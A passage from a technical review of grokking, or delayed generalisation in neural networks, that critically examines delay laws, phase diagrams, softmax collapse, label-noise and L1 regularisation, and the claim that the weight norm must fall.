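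In a modular-addition network, the delay was nearly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a log-log slope of 1.01 (exact proportionality would give 1). The theory is only a local approximation for such networks, and Kim found that changes in the features affected the numbers. Kim also lists what the theory leaves out, including the abrupt jump in test accuracy, adaptive optimisers, and how the delay depends on the amount of training data.

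### The norm-separation delay law

Truong and colleagues propose a law that needs only the norm and the training settings. If V is the squared weight norm, the delay is of order

(1/γ) · log(V_mem/V_post)

where V_mem is the value at memorisation and V_post the value after generalisation. The rate γ is ηλ for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and at least ηλ for AdamW. They tested the law in 293 runs, of which 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of three particular bits are 1. For the modular tasks they used a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW. They measured the delay from 99 per cent training accuracy to 99 per cent validation accuracy.

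The proof assumes that the outputs are linear in the weights once the network fits its data. Truong and colleagues' justification for this assumption requires a width far above 2,000, but the transformer's width was 128. They reply that the norm's decay in the experiments was almost perfectly exponential. But weight decay can produce such a curve even when the outputs are not linear in the weights, so the good fit does not test the assumption.

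The proof's upper bound on the delay also treats the training gradient as zero during the slow phase, although that gradient slows the fall in norm. Without it, the weights would keep shrinking until the network no longer fit the training data. The matching lower bound is more secure because the norm cannot fall much faster than weight decay shrinks it.

The main test varied λ for addition modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs at each value of λ. The last column shows the adjusted delay, which is the delay multiplied by λ and divided by log(V_mem/V_post). The adjusted delay would be constant if the law were exact.

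| λ | Runs that generalised | Mean step of generalisation | V_mem | V_post | Adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 434 |
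| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – |

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0, the mean step of generalisation falls sixfold, whereas a pure 1/λ law predicts a tenfold fall. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller norm ratio under strong decay, but the logarithm of the ratio rises from 1.94 to 2.28 over this range. A better explanation is that the step of generalisation includes the time needed to memorise the data, which was longer at λ = 1.0. The adjusted delay, which is the delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio, falls from 625 to 434. These values imply that the delay itself fell from about 12,100 steps to about 990, or twelvefold. That is more than 1/λ predicts, and the norm ratio does not account for the excess, because the adjusted delay would be constant if it did.

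The size of the adjusted delay shows that γ = ηλ is missing a factor of 2. If weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, it multiplies their squared norm by about 1 − 2ηλ. The adjusted delay should then be 1/(2η) = 500, which is close to the values in the table, while γ = ηλ gives 1,000. Truong and colleagues fitted a rate of 0.0014 to the squared norm, compared it with ηλ = 0.001, and concluded that AdamW amplifies weight decay by 41 per cent. The rate should be compared with 2ηλ = 0.002, so the fitted decay is 30 per cent slower than weight decay alone would produce. The law holds only up to a constant, so this correction does not change its general form.

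At the weak extreme, λ = 0.01, the runs failed mainly because they were too short. They lasted only 15,000 steps, while scaling up the result for λ = 0.1 suggests a delay of around 120,000, and the norm was still falling when they ended. Truong and colleagues say instead that these runs had almost no norm gap to close.

Very strong weight decay keeps the network from ever reaching a high norm. The three runs that generalised at λ = 2 had the same squared norm at memorisation as at the end, so the law predicts a delay of about zero. Unless they also memorised very late, the law is wrong for these runs. Truong and colleagues also claim that any delay requires a higher norm at memorisation, which the next section examines.

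The learning-rate results fit less well. With λ = 1, reducing the learning rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, raised the mean step of generalisation 119-fold, from 840 to 100,350. Truong and colleagues report a straight-line fit against 1/η that explains 92 per cent of the variance, but the line has an intercept of about −10,700 steps. At their standard learning rate of 0.001, it predicts a slightly negative step of generalisation, which is impossible.

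In a sweep over seven moduli, the measured delay correlated strongly with the predicted delay (r = 0.91), but the formula did not predict its size accurately. From modulus 53 to modulus 127, the predicted delay fell by 40 per cent and the measured delay by 72 per cent. For multiplication modulo 97, the formula gives about 2,050 steps, but the measured delay was 3,320.

### Predicting the delay during training

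Truong and colleagues use the law to predict the delay soon after a network has memorised its data. They record the squared norm at memorisation, fit an exponential curve to the norm over the next 50 to 100 steps, and take the decay rate and final norm from the curve. Across 60 runs with different random seeds, 50 of them with an equals sign in the input, the mean absolute error was 34.6 per cent. The method overestimated the delay in 57 runs, and every prediction was within a factor of two.

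This accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because the actual delays varied by only about 19 per cent from seed to seed. Always guessing the average delay, if it were already known, would give an error of roughly 15 per cent. All the runs also used the same task, learning rate and weight decay, so they do not show that the method works at new settings, where a prediction would be most useful. The missing factor of 2 may explain much of the bias. If the fitted rate was again about 0.0014, replacing it with 2ηλ = 0.002 would bring the average prediction within about 6 per cent of the actual delay.

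Truong and colleagues also compared AdamW with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. All five AdamW runs generalised, but none of the SGD runs even memorised the training data, because weight decay drove the weights almost to zero first. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so it can still make useful updates when the plain gradients are too small to counteract the decay.

The comparison shows that one pair of settings suits AdamW and not SGD. It does not establish Truong and colleagues' suggestion that grokking requires an adaptive optimiser. Lyu and colleagues obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and a weight decay of 0.0001, and Pracher and colleagues obtained it in thousands of runs without an adaptive optimiser.

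### Phase diagrams

Pracher and colleagues mapped how the outcome depends on the learning rate and weight decay together. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps at each of 7,560 combinations, with learning rates from 0.1 to 100 and weight decays from 0.000005 to 0.002. Using an accuracy of 90 per cent as the threshold, they sorted the runs into four groups:

- **Memorisation:** the network fitted the training data but had not generalised by the end.
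- **Grokking:** training and test accuracy were both high at the end.
- **Forgetting:** the network fitted the training data and later lost the fit.
- **No fitting:** the network never fitted the training data.

The memorisation region lies where ηλ is small. Its border with the grokking region roughly follows η = 0.00011/λ, which corresponds to a delay of about 2.6/(ηλ). For one of the memorising runs, with η = 0.87 and λ = 0.000033, this rule predicts generalisation at around step 91,000, so that network may only have needed more training. The border therefore depends on the length of training and does not mark a limit beyond which the network can never generalise.

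Such a limit appears at strong weight decay. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, described earlier, the kernel strength Λ along a useful direction grows until it balances weight decay at

Λ* = √(λ² + ay) − λ

where a measures the feedback from output to kernel, y is the size of the target, and λ is in units that absorb the scaling of the loss. They assume that the network generalises when Λ reaches some threshold Λ_g. Stronger decay speeds up the approach to Λ* but also lowers Λ*. Once λ reaches (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g), the threshold is out of reach. With ay = 1 and Λ_g = 0.8, for example, this happens at λ = 0.225.

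Just below this cutoff, Λ approaches the threshold more and more slowly, and the delay grows as the logarithm of one over the distance to the cutoff. As weight decay increases, the delay should therefore shrink and then lengthen. The late successes of Truong and colleagues at λ = 2 look like this lengthening, although the theory does not cover transformers trained with AdamW.

Still stronger decay prevents the network from maintaining its fit to the training data, which produces the forgetting region. In one example, training accuracy reached 95 per cent but ended at 20 per cent, much like the collapse that Lyu and colleagues saw. At learning rates above about 19, training becomes unstable even when weight decay is weak.

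The observed regions have the predicted arrangement, but the fit supports the mechanism only weakly, because Pracher and colleagues did not measure Λ in these runs and chose the starting strength, the threshold and two other constants to match the observed border. The fitted threshold is only 0.03 per cent above the starting strength, and the fitted growth is 25 times slower than their equation gives. They treat these as effective values that do not measure how much the kernel grows. At weak decay, the observed border is also somewhat steeper than either prediction, with η varying as λ^(−1.17), compared with λ^(−1) in the original prediction and λ^(−0.90) in the fitted curve.

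A second grid of 1,890 transformers showed a similar pattern, although these networks are not homogeneous. Each grid used one set of initial weights and one data split, so the maps do not show how much the borders would vary between seeds.

Multiplying the number of steps by ηλ puts different experiments on a common scale. For runs that follow the simple formula, this product estimates log(A/B).

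| Experiment | ηλ × steps |
|---|---|
| Transformers, addition modulo 23 | 0.9 |
| Transformers with AdamW, addition modulo 97 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Two-layer ReLU network, addition modulo 97 | 2 |
| Two-layer ReLU networks, addition modulo 23 | 2.6 |
| Completion of a 97 × 97 multiplication table | 10 |
| ReLU network fitted to ten points | 100 |

The modular-addition experiments agree to within a factor of three, even though their weight decays range from less than 0.0001 to 1. For these tasks, 1/(ηλ) is a useful first estimate of the delay. The other two experiments, by Lyu and colleagues and by Boursier and colleagues, show that this estimate can be far too short elsewhere. The weights in those experiments may have had further to shrink, or the loss may have slowed the shrinking.

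### What shortens the delay

The best-tested way to shorten the delay is to increase weight decay, λ, within the range that still allows a good fit. This worked with plain gradient descent and AdamW, and with both fixed and learned features. To leading order, the delay is proportional to 1/λ in all the theories. The useful range of λ depends on the optimiser and the scaling of the loss. Truong and colleagues found that a value of 1 worked well for AdamW, while Pracher and colleagues found that networks trained by plain gradient descent stopped generalising at about 0.0007. Raising the learning rate, η, also shortens the delay until training becomes unstable, but the AdamW results show that the delay need not be proportional to 1/η.

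Smaller initial weights also shorten the delay. The evidence includes the sweep by Lyu and colleagues and the ridge-regression proof, in which the initial weights cause the entire delay. In a network that learns features, small initial weights can also bypass the kernel regime, so the delay may shrink by more than a logarithm suggests. But Boursier and Flammarion found that with small initial weights, early alignment can leave some networks unable to fit their data.

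Reducing the output scale makes training less lazy without changing the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues found that this removed the delay on handwritten digits and in a transformer trained on modular addition, and shortened it in polynomial regression. But the formulas for the weight-decay timescale do not include the output scale, so they cannot be used to predict how much a given reduction will shorten the delay.

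In Pracher and colleagues' paired experiment, a temporary penalty that pulled the early kernel towards that of a trained network shortened the delay by about a third. Their equation predicts a shorter delay, because a network that starts with a stronger useful kernel needs to change less. The method is of limited practical use, since it needs a network that has already learned the task.

More training data can also shorten the delay sharply, as Power and colleagues showed in their S₅ experiments. Neither the delay law nor Kim's formula predicts this dependence, because in both the amount of data can affect the delay only through quantities, such as the norm at memorisation or the size of the slow component, that have to be measured or calculated separately for each training set.

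## Delayed generalisation without weight decay or without a falling norm

Fort and Scherlis (2019), in *The Goldilocks Zone*, described a narrow range of weight norms within which networks generalise better. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) used this zone to explain grokking. On their account, a network with large initial weights fits its training data while its norm is still too high, and it generalises once weight decay has brought the norm into the zone. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delay generalisation further. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews by using large initial weights and a small weight decay. They also argued that some weight decay is crucial, because otherwise the norm would not reach the zone.

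### The objection from rescaling

Lyu and colleagues object that this account does not explain why such a zone should exist, since rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network leaves its answers unchanged. Rescaling can therefore take a network that has grokked far outside the zone without reducing its test accuracy. Shrinking the weights of a network that has only memorised its data can bring its norm into the zone, but its test accuracy stays at chance. So no particular norm is necessary or sufficient for accurate answers in a homogeneous classifier.

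Rescaling does change the test loss, which can make the norm look more important than it is. Suppose a two-class classifier gets every training example and 90 per cent of test examples right, and all its scores have the same size s. Its training loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), falls steadily towards zero as s grows. Its test loss is

0.9 · log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^s)

which falls from 0.69 at s = 0 to 0.33 at s = 2.2, then rises to 1.0 at s = 10. Plotted against the norm, the test loss has a best range in the middle, although the classifier gives the same answers throughout.

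The norm can still affect which classifier the network learns, because large initial weights tend to make training lazy, as Kumar and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits suggests.

The rescaling objection does not apply to regression, where multiplying the outputs by a constant spoils the fit. In classification, comparing norms at equal loss avoids the objection, as Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) do in *Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency*. They propose that a network contains one mechanism that memorises and another that generalises, and that the generalising mechanism takes longer to learn but can reach the same loss with smaller weights.

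Kumar and colleagues reject this explanation because the norm rose in their runs, both in modular addition and in polynomial regression. But they compare the final norm with the norm at earlier times, when the fit was worse, whereas Varma and colleagues compare solutions with the same loss. In the polynomial model, the rise is also unavoidable. Because the experiment subtracts the network's initial output, any weights that reproduce the target exactly must satisfy

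M = M₀ + ββᵀ/(Aε)

where M₀ is the initial value of M, the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. Their squared norm therefore exceeds the initial one by N‖β‖²/(Aε), however the network is trained. The experiment does refute the claim that the norm has to fall during grokking. It does not show whether the solution that generalises has a larger or smaller norm than a memorising solution with an equally good fit.

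### Classification without weight decay

Classification is the clearest case of late improvement without weight decay, because the usual losses never reach zero and the weights keep changing. As Boursier and colleagues point out, Chizat and Bach plotted a delayed transition of this kind in 2020, two years before the term "grokking" was introduced.

To see how long the improvement takes, Lyu and colleagues repeated their modular-addition experiment with λ = 0. They used full-batch gradient descent with steps small enough to stay close to gradient flow, so that neither noise nor instability could act as a hidden regulariser. Progress would have become far too slow with a constant learning rate, so they divided the learning rate by the current loss, which makes the steps longer as the gradient shrinks. They measured time as the sum of the learning rates.

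The network soon classified all its training examples correctly, but test accuracy rose from about 0 to 100 per cent only between times 10^100 and 10^10,000. With weight decay, the same network had needed about ten million steps, or 20,000 time units.

These times are so long because the loss falls roughly as 1/t under gradient flow. The margin of the correct answer over the other answers is about log(1/loss), so it grows only as log t. Between the two times above, it rises from about 230 to about 23,000. In a network of degree 2, a hundredfold increase in the margin requires at most a tenfold increase in the norm. The network thus generalises while its norm grows and its margin improves relative to that norm. Lyu and colleagues note that slow convergence is expected, since even in linear logistic regression the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks only as (log log t)/log t.

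A delay without weight decay can also be short. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a delay occurs in a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent. The inputs form four clusters, centred at a, −a, b and −b. The clusters at a and −a belong to one class and those at b and −b to the other, but a constant fraction of the training labels are wrong. If a linear classifier without an offset gets the cluster at a right, it must get the one at −a wrong, so it does no better than chance.

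After a single step, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but it behaves like a linear classifier and its test accuracy is close to chance. After more steps, it generalises almost as well as possible while still fitting the wrong labels. The network moves from a nearly linear solution to one with learned features, much as in the two-phase account, but without weight decay to drive the change. According to Lyu and colleagues, the proof does not establish whether the transition is sharp.

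Adaptive optimisers may be another cause. Thilak and colleagues (2022) observed that the norm of the last layer grew in repeated cycles during training with such optimisers. They call these cycles slingshots and linked them to grokking. Slingshots might help explain Power and colleagues' original division run, which used Adam without weight decay. They cannot explain every case, because plain gradient descent also produces grokking.

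### When rounding errors stop training

Ordinary computer arithmetic could not follow gradient flow to the margins reached in Lyu and colleagues' run. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the correct score exceeds every other score by about 17, the computer rounds the probability of the correct answer to 1 and the loss to 0. The gradient that would raise the correct score further is then exactly zero.

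*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this failure softmax collapse and argues that it prevents many networks from grokking without regularisation. One remedy is to compute the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, which raises the limit on the margin from about 17 to about 37. If margins grow as log t under gradient flow, reaching the higher limit would take about e²⁰, or 500 million, times as long. In the paper's experiments, networks with a 64-bit softmax collapsed later, and their test performance improved more before the collapse.

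The other remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential eˣ in the softmax with x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. If the correct answer scores 99 and a wrong one scores −99, the wrong answer's probability is one ten-thousandth of the correct one's, compared with a ratio of e^(−198) with the ordinary softmax. The training error therefore stays large enough for the computer to represent. With StableMax and no regularisation, networks with two hidden layers of 200 units grokked on three common datasets, and the paper reports that avoiding collapse also led to generalisation in transformers.

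The paper concludes that weight decay may cause both grokking and a falling norm, without the fall being necessary for grokking. Its results suggest that weight decay also keeps the scores small enough for training to continue. With a weight decay of λ = 0.0001, the margins settle at around log(1/λ), or about 9, well below the limit of 17.

Preventing collapse allows training to continue, but it does not explain why further training leads to a better solution. Margin maximisation is one possible explanation, but Lyu and colleagues' network began to generalise at a margin of about 230, which a 64-bit softmax could not reach. The networks with a 64-bit softmax must therefore have improved at much smaller margins. The standard margin theorems also assume that the loss falls exponentially as the scores grow, which is not the case with StableMax.

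### Random labels as a substitute for weight decay

Noise can move the weights even after a network has fitted its data exactly. Lyu and colleagues give an example based on the theory in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2022). The example uses the diagonal linear network from earlier sections, with normally distributed inputs and a true rule that depends on only κ of the d coordinates. At each step, training picks one example, adds fresh noise with variance 1 to its label, and takes a gradient step on the squared error.

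The theorem applies when the number of examples n is at least a constant times κ log d and at most a fixed fraction of d. With high probability, gradient flow without noise then reaches weights that fit the training data exactly but have a test error of at least a constant times the squared length of the true coefficient vector. Noisy training with a small learning rate η first reaches the same weights and leaves them only after on the order of 1/η² steps. After T/η² steps, it has reached other weights that also fit the data exactly, and their test error tends to zero as T grows.

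Lyu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to a fall in the sharpness (curvature) of the training loss. Label noise makes the weights fluctuate around the zero-loss set, and over many steps these fluctuations move them towards parts of the set where the loss is flatter.

The two-weight model f = (u² − v²)x makes the drift easy to calculate. With the single input x = 1, let r be the training error and ξ the label noise. One step changes the weights to

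u(1 − s) and v(1 + s), where s = 4η(r + ξ)

The terms linear in s cancel in the product of the weights, which becomes uv(1 − s²), so the product shrinks whatever the sign of the noise. Once r is small, the product shrinks by a fraction of about 16η² per step on average. Weight decay would shrink it by a fraction of 2ηλ per step, so the noise acts like weight decay with λ = 8η.

For η = 0.001, the product falls to a hundredth of its value in about 290,000 steps. Reducing η to 0.0001 slows the fit about tenfold but the drift a hundredfold, so the delay grows relative to the fitting time.

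In this model, sharpness is nearly proportional to the squared norm. On the zero-loss set, the second derivatives of the loss sum to 8(u² + v²), which is 8 times the squared norm. With many coordinates, each coordinate's contribution is weighted by the average square of its inputs, which is close to 1 for the data in the theorem. The theorem shows that delayed generalisation does not require explicit weight decay, but the norm still falls in the late phase.

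In deeper networks, the solution with the lower norm can be the sharper one. Take a product of three weights, f = w₁w₂w₃, fitted to 1. The squared norm is 16.5 for the weights (4, ½, ½) and 8.1 for (¼, 2, 2). Sharpness is proportional to 1/w₁² + 1/w₂² + 1/w₃², which is 8.1 for the first solution and 16.5 for the second. The second therefore has the smaller penalty under weight decay, while the first has the smaller implicit penalty under label noise.

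### Can regression show a delay without weight decay?

Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues report grokking in polynomial regression without weight decay. The papers disagree partly because they define grokking differently. Boursier and colleagues describe a training loss that falls to zero and stays there while the test loss plateaus and later falls. Kumar and colleagues require only that the training loss fall while the test loss does not, and that the test loss fall later. Their networks have a low training loss at the start of the late phase but do not fit the training data exactly.

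Under the stricter definition, the claim holds for noise-free gradient flow, which stops at an exact fit. Kim also lists grokking without weight decay as something the theory of the grokking subspace does not explain. But the label-noise theorem covers regression without weight decay, and in its limit the training loss is zero throughout the late phase. The claim therefore also requires training without label noise.

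Under the looser definition, even a linear model with two weights can show the delay. The model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the true rule is y = 2x₂. The training set contains two examples, (1, 1) with target 2 and (0.05, −0.05) with target −0.1. The weights start at (0, 0) and follow gradient flow on the sum of squared errors, without weight decay. The test error is again the expected squared error on standard normal inputs.

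| Time | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training error | Test error | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 4.01 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.3 | (0.98, 1.01) | 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.41 |
| 230 | (0.10, 1.90) | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 1.90 |
| limit | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

By time 1.3, the training error has fallen by more than 99 per cent, but the test error has fallen by only half. The rest of the test error takes over a hundred times as long to disappear, and the norm rises throughout. The second example has such small inputs that it adds little to the training error and corrects the weights only slowly. Weight decay would make the result worse here. With λ = 0.01, the weights would settle near (0.5, 1.5), where the test error is 0.5.

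The example also indicates when a nearly exact fit leaves room for a large late change. If F is the remaining training loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in the directions that affect it, gradient flow can travel a further distance of at most

√(2F/μ)

In the example, F is about 0.01 at time 1.3 and μ is also 0.01, so the weights can still move by about 1.4, the distance they have left to go. If μ were 1, they could move by only 0.14. Boursier and colleagues assume that μ stays above a fixed positive constant, so under their assumptions the weights can move only slightly once F is close to zero, unless weight decay moves them.

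### Delays that depend on how one counts correct answers

Some reported delays in regression depend on an arbitrary threshold. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2024) analyse ordinary linear regression and count an answer as correct if its error is below a small threshold. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, test accuracy can then provably jump. Kumar and colleagues found the same dependence on the threshold in their student–teacher experiment.

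Such a delay can arise even when training and test errors fall at the same rate from the beginning. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of e^(−rt) on test examples and a tenth of that on training examples, and an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.001 of the target. Training accuracy reaches 95 per cent at time 5.3/r, when test accuracy is only about 16 per cent. Test accuracy reaches 95 per cent at 7.6/r. If the threshold were 3 instead, nearly every answer would count as correct from the start, and there would be no delay.

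The two-weight example above does not depend on a threshold in this way, because its test error barely changes for a long time after the training error has fallen. Kumar and colleagues recommend looking at the loss for this reason. They argue that accuracy is less arbitrary in classification on modular arithmetic, since an answer is either right or wrong.

### Penalties on other properties of the weights

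Weight decay penalises the Euclidean norm, but a small penalty on another property can also delay generalisation. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Junior shows that if some model with sparse or low-rank weights generalises, gradient descent with a small penalty favouring that property leads to grokking. The penalties studied include the L1 norm and the nuclear norm. Earlier, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) proved that a sharp transition occurs in a linear classification problem with both L1 and L2 penalties, and estimated when it occurs.

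With an L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm can rise during the whole of training. Consider once more the linear model with the single training example x = (1, 2) and target 1, and suppose that the true coefficients are (0, 0.5). Starting from (0, 0), gradient flow with a small penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) quickly comes close to (0.2, 0.4), the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Its test error is 0.05. The penalty then moves the weights along the zero-loss set at the constant velocity

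dw/dt = λ(−0.4, 0.2)

They reach the true coefficients after time 0.5/λ. Between the two solutions, the test error falls from 0.05 to 0 while the Euclidean norm rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

The delay also depends on the distance the weights must travel, in a different way for each penalty. Weight decay weakens as the weights shrink, which is why its formulas contain a logarithm. An L1 penalty applies the same force to large and small weights, so doubling the distance doubles the time. Both delays are still proportional to 1/λ.

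Junior also reports that adding layers can make a network grok, or lose its ability to generalise, without any explicit penalty. In many runs without weight decay, the Euclidean norm grew while the model generalised. So a falling norm is one sign of the general mechanism, in which a weak preference slowly selects among solutions that fit the data.

### Grokking without gradient descent

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, observed grokking in a model that has no hidden layers and does not learn by gradient descent. Their recursive feature machine starts with a standard kernel predictor that fits the training data exactly. It then measures how strongly the prediction responds to changes in the input, by averaging the matrix

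∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

over the training inputs, where the gradient is with respect to x and not the weights. This matrix shows which combinations of input coordinates matter to the predictor. The method uses it to stretch those combinations and shrink the others, fits a new kernel predictor to the transformed inputs, and repeats the process.

On modular arithmetic, the training loss was zero in every round, but test accuracy rose from near zero to 100 per cent. There was no weight decay between rounds. Every round used the smallest-norm predictor for its kernel, including the first, when the predictor failed on test data, so the improvement came from changing the kernel.

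These experiments separate feature learning from the dynamics of gradient descent more clearly than any experiment on a neural network can. They do not show that neural networks grok for the same reason, but Mallinar and colleagues found similar structure in the features of neural networks trained on the same tasks, which makes a common explanation more plausible.

### The claim that the norm must fall

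Truong and colleagues state the opposite view as a theorem. They claim that a network trained with a first-order method and weight decay can generalise after a delay only if its squared norm at memorisation, V_mem, is greater than its squared norm after generalisation, V_post. To prove this, they suppose that V_mem is no greater than V_post. Weight decay then prevents the norm from rising, so it stays at or below V_post. They conclude that the network has either generalised already or will do so without a delay of the kind they study.

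The proof needs a norm at or below V_post to imply generalisation, but they assume only that a norm well above V_post implies a higher validation loss. The needed implication fails for homogeneous classifiers, since a memorising network can be rescaled to an arbitrarily small norm, as in the argument against the Goldilocks zone. The last step of the proof also excludes only delays "under the norm-separation mechanism", which makes the theorem nearly circular. Their formal definition of memorisation even requires V_mem to be much larger than V_post.

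A weaker statement does hold. Gradient flow with weight decay never increases the regularised loss F + (λ/2)‖w‖². If F is the training loss at memorisation, the squared norm can therefore rise afterwards by at most

2F/λ

Once the network has fitted its data as closely as weight decay allows, F is of order λ² and the norm can hardly rise. In the limit that Boursier and colleagues study, any movement along the zero-loss set must reduce the norm, so a late change in predictions always comes with a fall in norm, though the fall may be small.

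If F is large compared with λ, the norm can rise while the network generalises. This happens in the two-example regression problem above when a weight decay of 0.0001 is added. The training error falls to about 0.01 by time 1.3, and the test error falls much later. The squared norm rises from about 2 at time 1.3 to about 4 at the end. This is first-order training with weight decay, so it contradicts the theorem if memorisation means a low training error rather than an exact fit. In their experiments, Truong and colleagues count 99 per cent training accuracy as memorisation.

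The modular-addition run of He and colleagues may be another exception, since test accuracy approached 100 per cent while the norm was still rising despite strong weight decay. The norm fell later, however, so whether the run counts as an exception depends on when one measures V_post.

Truong and colleagues' theorem requires weight decay, so it does not apply to most of the other cases, including Lyu and colleagues' run with λ = 0, the StableMax networks, a pure L1 penalty and the recursive feature machine. These cases do not contradict the theorem, but they still count against the paper's broader description of grokking as a transition driven by the norm.

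Fifteen runs on sparse parity are cited as evidence for the theorem. In these runs, the norm was higher at the end than at memorisation, and there was no delay. They agree with the theorem, but because none of them had a delay, they could not show whether a delay can occur without a falling norm. The three late successes at λ = 2 described in the previous section are a better test. Their norm did not fall after memorisation, so they contradict the theorem unless they also memorised their training data very late.
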